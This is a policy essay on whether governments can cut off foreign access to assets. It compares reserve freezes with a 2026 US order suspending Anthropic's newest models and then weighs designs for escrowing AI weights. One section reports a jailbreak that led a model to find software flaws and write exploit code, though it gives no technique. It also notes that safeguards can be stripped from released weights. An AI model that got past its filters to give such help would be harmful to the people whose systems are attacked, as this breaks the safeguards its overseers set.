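Suppose ten states that fear sanctions each have $30 billion of reserves, 60 per cent of it in dollars, and each sells half its dollars for yuan. Together they sell $90 billion, which halves each state's dependence on the dollar but lowers the dollar's share of world reserves by only 0.7 percentage points. Exchange rates changed that share by about twice as much in a single quarter of 2025.

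The states with the most reason to fear a Western freeze may also report the least about their reserves, so official figures may miss much of their activity. China has not disclosed the currencies of its reserves since 2020. Weiss notes that World Gold Council estimates of official gold purchases after 2021 are more than double the purchases reported to the IMF, and that analysts suspect China, Russia and Saudi Arabia of most of the unreported buying.

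Hidden holdings can also suggest that a government is not avoiding dollars. *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), by Brad Setser and Alex Etra for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that Chinese state banks hold several trillion dollars of foreign assets outside the official reserves. About 70 per cent of the commercial banks' offshore foreign currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 per cent of China's official reserves when it last disclosed the figure. The United States could block these dollars too, so a government that expected a freeze soon would probably not have let its banks build up so many.

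### Leaving a custodian without leaving the dollar

COFER also doesn't show when a state keeps its dollar bonds but moves them to a different custodian. Setser thinks China did this. In *Finding China in the U.S. TIC Data*, he shows that China's bond holdings with American custodians began to fall just after the 2022 freeze. He thinks China also moved some bonds out of Euroclear, which pays the owner of frozen bonds no interest once they mature. But he estimates that 50 to 55 per cent of China's reserves are still in US assets.

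This is the best evidence that a large depositor reacted to the freeze by changing custodians. It is indirect, because Setser has to infer China's holdings from sudden rises in other countries' figures, and he calls the work "as much an art as a science". Even before the freeze, China had reasons to avoid American custodians, such as keeping its portfolio private.

The bonds' likely destinations matter more for the deterrent. Setser looks for the missing bonds in Britain, France, Luxembourg and Canada, all of which joined the freeze on Russia. Spreading bonds among these countries might hide how much China owns and keep any one custodian from holding too much, but it would not protect China if the same governments acted together again.

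Euroclear's total assets in custody show no sign that depositors left in large numbers, but bond and share prices affect this total far more than central banks do. Euroclear held €34.9 trillion in September 2022, 3.5 per cent less than a year earlier, which implies about €36.2 trillion in September 2021. By September 2026 it held €46 trillion, 27 per cent more than five years earlier. Prices fell in 2022, and Euroclear credited strong stock markets for part of its record in 2024.

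According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation*, 103 central banks hold reserves at Euroclear. If they had withdrawn €500 billion since 2021, that would have lowered Euroclear's total holdings by only about 1 per cent. The total rules out a mass departure by Euroclear's clients, but central banks could have withdrawn a lot of money without visibly changing it.

### Warnings before the 2025 summit

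The best-known threat from a depositor was about confiscation. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted to G7 governments that it might sell some European bonds if they seized Russia's reserves. The Saudi finance ministry denied making threats. By then the G7 had decided to use only the income from the reserves, but its members also had legal and financial reasons for this, and Bloomberg's report does not show which reason was decisive.

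The Reparations Loan raised similar worries. In late November 2025 Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned EU leaders that investors outside Europe would see the loan as confiscation, and that European governments might have to pay more to borrow. Euroclear had an obvious interest in stopping the plan, but it also knew its clients better than any government did.

The ECB declined to back the loan with emergency cash because the EU treaties forbid it to finance governments. On 16 December, two days before the summit, Fitch put Euroclear Bank's AA credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, mainly because the bank might have to repay Russia before it got its own money back. Neither decision depended on whether other central banks would leave, though a downgrade could have prompted some to do so.

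Foreign investors did not visibly pull back from the euro area while the EU debated the loan. They bought more than €850 billion of euro area shares and bonds in 2025, close to the record. Most were probably private investors, who have less to fear from a dispute between states. Some may also have expected Belgium to block the loan.

### How much this restrains a host

Concern for their reputation has done little to stop governments from freezing reserves. It did not prevent the 2022 freeze of Russia's reserves or the EU's decision to make that freeze indefinite. Most depositors do not expect to be targeted next, and those that expect it have few good alternatives when the main Western governments act together. A country that froze reserves alone would risk losing more depositors.

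Confiscation would probably alarm depositors more than a freeze, and even a small reaction could be expensive. If investors demanded an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on €10 trillion of government debt, the cost would eventually reach €10 billion a year. Officials had good reason to take the warnings seriously even without proof that depositors were leaving. But Belgium's main demand in December 2025 was a guarantee against losses, and fear for the euro's reputation did not stop most of the other governments from supporting the loan. That fear looks like a real but secondary reason why Russia still owns its reserves.

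Better data on custodians could change this assessment. The deterrent would look stronger if Euroclear and its Luxembourg rival Clearstream published how much they hold for central banks and the figures showed large withdrawals since 2022, especially if the securities had gone to custodians in China or the Gulf. Figures on the currencies held by states on poor terms with the West would also help. A confiscation would be the clearest test. Urbain's warning would prove right if central banks then cut the euro's share of their reserves by several percentage points at constant exchange rates. If they kept buying euros, as they did in the spring of 2026, future hosts would have much less reason to worry about their reputation.

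## What happened when a government cut off access to AI models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised to cooperate. The order shut down a hosted service, which customers used over the internet on computers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. Nobody tested whether an escrowed copy of the weights would have helped.

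### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5 only to some members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger filters against dangerous requests.

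Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials by Friday morning.

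Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. The models were still online when the order arrived at 5.21 p.m., the time given in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

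By about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reported. The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so American customers lost the models too. The government may have wanted this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

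### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, focused on the jailbreak. He said it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its product on sale over safety.

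Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

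This evidence is strong on what Amazon found, but it doesn't fully resolve the government's concern. If one request could get past Fable's filters, others might too, and the model behind those filters had Mythos's abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, which made it hard to dispute.

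### A private letter with immediate effect

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can send such a letter confidentially. The department had often used these letters to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

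The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so the department does not have to publish it afterwards either. Kessler said these letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

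Lutnick's letter required a licence for every kind of transfer to a foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Suppose an American company wants to share controlled software with a bank in Paris. The letter's terms would cover:

- **Export:** the company sends the software to Paris.
- **Re-export:** the bank sends it on to its office in Tokyo.
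- **In-country transfer:** the bank gives it to another firm in France.
- **Deemed export:** the company shows the source code to a Canadian engineer in California. The law treats this as an export to Canada, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident.

American export law can follow an item after it has left the country, which would matter for weights held in escrow abroad. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access because of the rule on deemed exports. The letter included a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

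### What Anthropic could have contested

Anthropic's best legal argument was that using a model over the internet is not an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

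The department had two possible replies. The first is that a foreign rival can train its own model on many of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. But under the department's own rules, potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. For the second, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that some answers, such as help with building cyberattack tools, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason to block the whole model. Rozenshtein considers the weights a much clearer target for export controls, so an escrow agent could not rely on Anthropic's best argument.

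Anthropic could also have challenged the order's breadth. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet it covered every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries. The letter also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that they said this power required.

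Another argument was that export controls exempt software that is already widely available. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, that using Fable online transfers no software, because in that case Anthropic had not really made the software available.

The 2018 act also rules out the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. There is no public sign that the company sued over the order, although it was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, did sue, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5,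 Mythos 5* (2026).

### How Anthropic got the order lifted

Anthropic obeyed the order, criticised it publicly and bargained. It had a stronger reason than Euroclear to seek a quick end to the order, because it lost business every day its models were offline.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. A US official told Axios that they argued Anthropic had already solved the problem, but that the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency wanted further fixes. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also flags more harmless requests from programmers.

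On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organisations as American, so the first easing did not cover Anthropic's foreign partners.

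Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

The department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and computing power for their research.

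Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Mythos 5 returned to its users in stages. It no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have access.

Other AI companies could see that the same might happen to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

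### What the allies said and did

Ten days before the order, Anthropic had announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join Project Glasswing. Each had to meet security requirements before using Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, so it is unclear how many had started by 12 June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited but did not have access. The EU first had to set up security arrangements, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

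European politicians treated the shutdown as a warning. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", and some lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". The EU had already announced a plan to rely less on American chips, cloud services and AI models, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations. At a G7 summit in France the following week, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. That would help allies given that status, but Washington could still revoke it.

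In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that the order was probably a response to a security problem and not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the shutdown also hit American customers and the letter did not single out Europe. But a European hospital or bank that depended on Fable would have lost access to it whatever the motive.

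A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the US government had asked the company some weeks earlier to end a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so without a formal order. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom of South Korea, which denied having links to China.

### Two earlier disputes over Microsoft services

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is therefore unclear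 whether Microsoft or the court closed the account.

The other case began on 18 July 2025, when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted without notice and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them. Nayara had an advantage over Khan because it sued in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business.

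### How the shutdown compares with the reserve freezes

| Case | Warning | Owner's or user's remedy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | None | Iran sued in London but settled before a ruling | 14 months |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | None | The central bank had no accepted representative in the US | $3.5 billion still blocked after five years |
| Russia, 2022 | Announced on a Saturday, in force on Monday | Cases pending in EU courts | More than four years so far |
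| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | A customer sued a week before the order ended | 18 days |

The AI order took effect about as fast as the freezes but ended much sooner, probably mainly because Anthropic could meet the government's demands itself by changing a filter and making promises. Euroclear, by contrast, can do nothing to end the war that keeps Russia's reserves blocked.

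The owner of frozen reserves also keeps its claim to them, whereas Anthropic's customers could not recover the days of access they lost. But Anthropic's older models stayed online, so a programmer could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening, while the Bank of Russia could not easily replace its euros.

Earlier warning would have helped a central bank more than it would have helped these customers. With an extra week, Iran or Russia could have moved money. A company that depended on Fable could have prepared to switch to another model, but it could not have kept Fable running without the weights.

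## How far do these lessons carry over to escrowed AI weights?

Anthropic's foreign customers or their governments could have kept Fable running after the June 2026 order if they had held a copy of the weights. Weight escrow is meant to provide that copy, but nobody appears to have published a full design for it. The nearest proposals use parts of the idea for other purposes. Frozen reserves are a good guide to how a host government would treat the custodian. They are a poorer guide to what happens after the weights are released, because any holder can copy the weights, while a reserve is mostly a debt that somebody else has to pay.

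### The nearest proposals

The closest scheme is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. The paper describes a project in which the United States and eight allies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the model's weights, give a part to each of the nine founders and require six of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

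The split is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI, whereas weight escrow is meant to supply a state that has lost access. The same cryptography could serve both purposes, but Forethought's voting rules would be a problem for escrow. Releasing weights takes two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could veto a release that six other founders had the technical means to carry out. The draft treaty in the appendix does not mention the split, and Forethought presents the note as unfinished, with its author not planning to continue it.

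Forethought modelled the project on Intelsat, an international communications satellite organisation that shared all its technical information with members. A comment under *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AI project could share less, giving founders only "encrypted chunks of the weights".

Other work on sharing AI does not cover escrow. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers sharing profits, access to AI systems, and resources such as computing power. It warns that powerful states could use such sharing to pressure weaker ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized powers build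 frontier models together. Members would have guaranteed access because they would own the models, but the blueprint leaves open whether they would license them, use them through a central operator or publish them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to placing a copy abroad. Under one option in its plan for a US-led partnership, a licensed body in a participating state would receive the model and serve users from there.

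Companies already sell escrow for AI systems. Codekeeper's vendor guide *What is AI escrow* describes a procedure in which the customer requests a release after an event such as the developer's bankruptcy. The escrow agent notifies the developer, allows time for a dispute and then delivers the files. This suits a customer whose supplier has failed. If the threat is a government, however, it could use the dispute period to issue an order blocking the release. The Algiers escrow avoided this danger in 1981 by paying out within hours.

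A weight escrow for states would also need a trigger that outsiders can check, such as "the state's users have had no access for seven days". The period is hard to choose. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so a seven-day trigger would have permanently released the weights over a dispute that ended 11 days later, while a 30-day trigger would not have released them.

### Reserves and weights compared

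| | Reserves | Escrowed weights | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the custodian holds | Mostly claims on a debtor | A file that can be copied | Mainly the beneficiary |
| Effect of waiting | The balance stays and may earn interest | The model falls behind newer ones | The host |
| After release | A government may be able to block or recover the money | Nobody can recall the copies | The beneficiary, but it gives the host more reason to refuse |
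| Protection from courts | Central bank immunity | None of its own | The host and private claimants |
| Use | Pays bills at once | Needs chips, power and staff | The host |

A central bank's dollar reserves are claims on other institutions, so it can spend them only if several institutions change their ledgers, and the host can stop any of them. AI weights are a file, and a custodian with a complete, readable copy can release it without anyone else's help. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. Sending that much over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, after which a blocking order can't prevent the release.

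Copying also means that nobody has to fund a release, because the developer still has its model. But it removes one reason for a custodian to resist surrendering the weights. Euroclear and Belgium resisted the Reparations Loan partly because it could have left a shortfall in Euroclear's accounts, and surrendering a copy of the weights would not leave one. The escrow contract could give the custodian a reason to resist by imposing a large financial penalty for failing to deliver, but the host's law might cancel that debt, as American sanctions law does for custodians that obey a blocking order.

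Money can earn interest while it is held, as it has at the Fund for the Afghan People, but a model loses value as it ages. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that released open models were more than six months behind closed ones, though only about three months behind in certain capabilities. This gap roughly indicates how long a frontier model keeps its lead before others can download something similar.

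AI models have improved especially fast at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier. At a steady rate, that is roughly a fourfold gain in 14 months, the length of Iran's freeze. The test cannot measure another sixfold gain, because the best model already completes more than half of the attack. But Woodward and Rogoyski think older models can still do much defensive work, such as sorting through computer logs and reviewing code.

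The developer would have to deposit each new model, so the host could also interfere by forbidding the next deposit while leaving the existing one alone. Within a year or so, the escrow would hold an outdated model. This could also affect how the law of countermeasures applies, because that law favours measures that a state can reverse. When a government lifts a freeze on money, the owner still has its balance, but releasing a model two years late does not restore what the beneficiary lost.

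In 2023 the United States let Iran's $6 billion move to Qatar and then stopped Iran from spending it. It could not do the same with weights that a beneficiary had already decrypted. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor users, update safeguards and cut off access, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The recipient can also remove safeguards and pass the model on. *The Closing Window* describes verifying deletion as an unsolved problem, so even a recipient that agreed to delete its copy could not prove it had.

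The June 2026 case shows why this would worry a host. If an escrow released Fable 5's weights without its filters, the beneficiary would have a model much closer to Mythos 5.

Escrowed weights would usually belong to a private developer, so they would lack the legal immunity that sovereign assets have. The developer's creditors might claim them or ask a court to stop a release. Immunity would matter less against the host government, since it did not prevent the freezes of Iran's, Afghanistan's or Russia's reserves. Governments could also grant an escrow body immunity by agreement, as Switzerland did for the Fund for the Afghan People.

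A government can spend money once it is unfrozen, but to use a released model it also needs specialised chips, called accelerators. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 of them for Kimi K3, its large open model released in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models for government and critical infrastructure on domestic computers costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing models and training people to operate them costs tens of millions more each year.

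A host that failed to stop a release could still refuse to sell chips to the beneficiary, and in practice those chips come from American companies. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that "you can't stockpile AI capability", because a supplier can always divert computing power to other uses. A state can stockpile weights and chips, but it has to buy the chips before the dispute begins. Renting a "sovereign" service may not be enough, since *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) finds that products sold under that name often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign companies without ending it.

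The deposit is also hard to check, because the beneficiary cannot look inside an encrypted file. *Proof of Retention* describes a way for a developer to prove that it still has a particular file without revealing the contents. But the file could consist entirely of zeros, so an independent auditor must first confirm that it contains the real model. The auditor could, for example, run the weights before the developer encrypts them and compare the model's answers with those of the public service.

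### Splitting a key among five custodians

Splitting a key is simpler than splitting a terabyte of weights. The developer encrypts the whole file and divides only the short key that unlocks it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a curve. If a release needs three shares, the curve is

y = k + ax + bx²

where k is the key and a and b are random numbers. Each custodian receives a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and so reveal k, which is its value at x = 0. Two points reveal nothing, because a curve through them exists for every possible key. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.)

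Suppose that five custodians hold shares and three are needed. Governments block each custodian with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Release fails if they block three, four or five custodians:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Release therefore fails about 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single custodian.

Now suppose that three of the five custodians are in a coalition of countries that acts together with probability 0.2, while the other two still face independent blocks. If the coalition acts, at most two shares are available and release fails. Otherwise, its three custodians have enough shares by themselves. Release therefore fails 20 per cent of the time, so the five custodians are no safer than one. The Bank of Russia had a similar problem in 2022.

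Requiring fewer shares makes a release harder to block but also makes an improper release easier. A thief might steal a share, or someone might threaten a custodian's staff or deceive them with a forged request. The last column below assumes that each custodian independently gives up its share improperly with probability 0.05.

| Shares needed | Release fails, independent blocks | Release fails, three in a coalition | Improper release |
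|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 22.6% |

Requiring two shares for release instead of three cuts the failure rate when there is a coalition by almost two-thirds, but makes an improper release about 20 times as likely. Choosing different custodians is a better solution. If only two of the five are in the coalition and release still requires three shares, release fails 10.4 per cent of the time and the chance of an improper release stays at 0.1 per cent. It is hard, though, to find a third custodian whose government really would decide independently.

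In some disputes, the founding countries in Forethought's proposal would not decide independently. Decryption requires six of the nine to agree, so four refusals would block it. At least six of the founders took part in freezing Russia's reserves: the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. They might behave differently if the country that had lost access were one of the six. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says the June 2026 restrictions reportedly extended even to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Custodians in the six countries that froze Russia's reserves might be reliable for an escrow that serves an American ally, but much less reliable for one that serves a state they all distrust.

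### Export rules that follow the weights

Sending weights abroad does not free them from American law. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the controls extended to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the controls covered these foreign-made weights only if they also met a test based on their destination.

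The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that the law behind it remained in force, and the government used that law against Anthropic in June 2026. Under terms like those of the June order, an American developer would need a licence to deposit weights with a custodian in Zurich. The custodian would need a second licence to send the weights to Brazil, and possibly a third to give them to a Swiss agency.

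Encrypting the weights does not remove the need for a licence, because the US Export Administration Regulations require one for handing over a decryption key if the sender knows it will release technology that itself needs a licence. The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose might also be subject to US controls, because it would train its models on American chips, and a revived version of the 2025 rule could cover models trained that way.

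Foreign courts do not have to enforce these rules, but the United States can punish a custodian in other ways, such as cutting off its supply of chips and software. PostFinance stopped handling payments to Cuba because it feared this kind of pressure.

### Four designs against a host's order

**A single custodian in the developer's country** would be in much the same position as the New York Fed. It could send the weights before a freezing order arrived, but releasing them afterwards would be a crime. It could then negotiate for a licence or challenge the order in court, though the model would become outdated during the case. This design protects a beneficiary if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, but it offers almost no protection against the developer's government.

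**A custodian in a neutral state** is safer once it has the weights, because the developer's government could only persuade or threaten it. Unlike a bank holding dollars, it would not need anyone in New York to complete the release. But neutrality may not last through a crisis, as Switzerland and the Bank for International Settlements showed in 2022. The type of institution may matter as much as the country. A public foundation that only held weights would have less to lose from American retaliation than a bank or cloud company.

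With **split keys**, an order to one custodian is not enough. Split keys also avoid the kind of veto that the United States has at the Fund for the Afghan People, where decisions must be unanimous. A three-out-of-four rule would have removed that veto. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a similar idea for AI chips, which would carry out an instruction only after several parties had signed it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws a parallel with permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until more than one authorised person agrees. These locks guard against improper use, but a weight escrow would also have to work when one of the parties objected. Splitting the keys among custodians still fails if enough of their governments act together.

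**If the beneficiary already has an encrypted copy**, the custodian only has to deliver the key. A typical key is 256 bits long, or 64 characters, so the custodian could read it over the telephone. The beneficiary could install chips, train staff and rehearse with another model in advance. But a custodian still has to hold the key, and its host government could block the release. The best protection would combine this design with a key split among custodians in countries that are unlikely to act together.

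This design would be riskier for the developer, because anyone who stole the key could decrypt a copy already outside its control. One safeguard is model locking, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as encrypting weights so that only authorised chips can run them, and only with a third party's approval. Model locking could make the developer's government more willing to allow the deposit, but it might also let that government stop the model later through the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allies from using such chips.

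### Would a host allow an escrow it cannot stop?

One objection to all four designs is that the developer's government controls the first deposit. It can refuse to license any escrow that it could not later block, and an escrow that it can block gives the beneficiary little security. For example, the US Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues also expect security agencies to oppose the open release of models that could serve as weapons.

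Governments sometimes give up control in return for something they want, as the United States did to free the hostages in 1981. Forethought lists what allies could offer Washington for a share in an AI project, including money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips, a market dominated by the Dutch company ASML. Forethought concedes that many of these demands look unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close.

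A host also has a commercial reason to make its promises believable. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Leicht similarly warns that exporters who cannot offer acceptable terms will lose customers, who will try to build their own AI instead. This is a good argument for offering allies some assurance, though not necessarily escrow. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend agreements between governments that include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. A host could break such an agreement, but it would have to do so openly and might owe compensation.

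Another compromise would be to put only older models in escrow. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the closed frontier. A closed model more than six months old would then be roughly as capable as one that anyone can download, so the host would risk little by letting the beneficiary take it, but the beneficiary would also gain little capability from it. The models most worth putting in escrow are less than six months old, which are also the ones a host most wants to control.

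An older model could still be valuable to a state that already depends on it. A hospital that has spent a year testing its software with one model may not be able to switch safely to another in a week, even if the two are equally capable. An escrow limited to older models could protect that hospital without giving its country access to frontier models. This version seems the most realistic because the host would give up the least.

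States can also prepare without escrow. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to store lawfully obtained open weights at home, along with enough chips to run them, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, wants development banks to fund open models as public goods and cites Switzerland's Apertus as an example.

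The drawback is a weaker model, at least for some tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off. A state that mainly needs to keep hospitals and ministries working may find that gap easier to accept than the risk that a custodian won't be allowed to deliver the weights.
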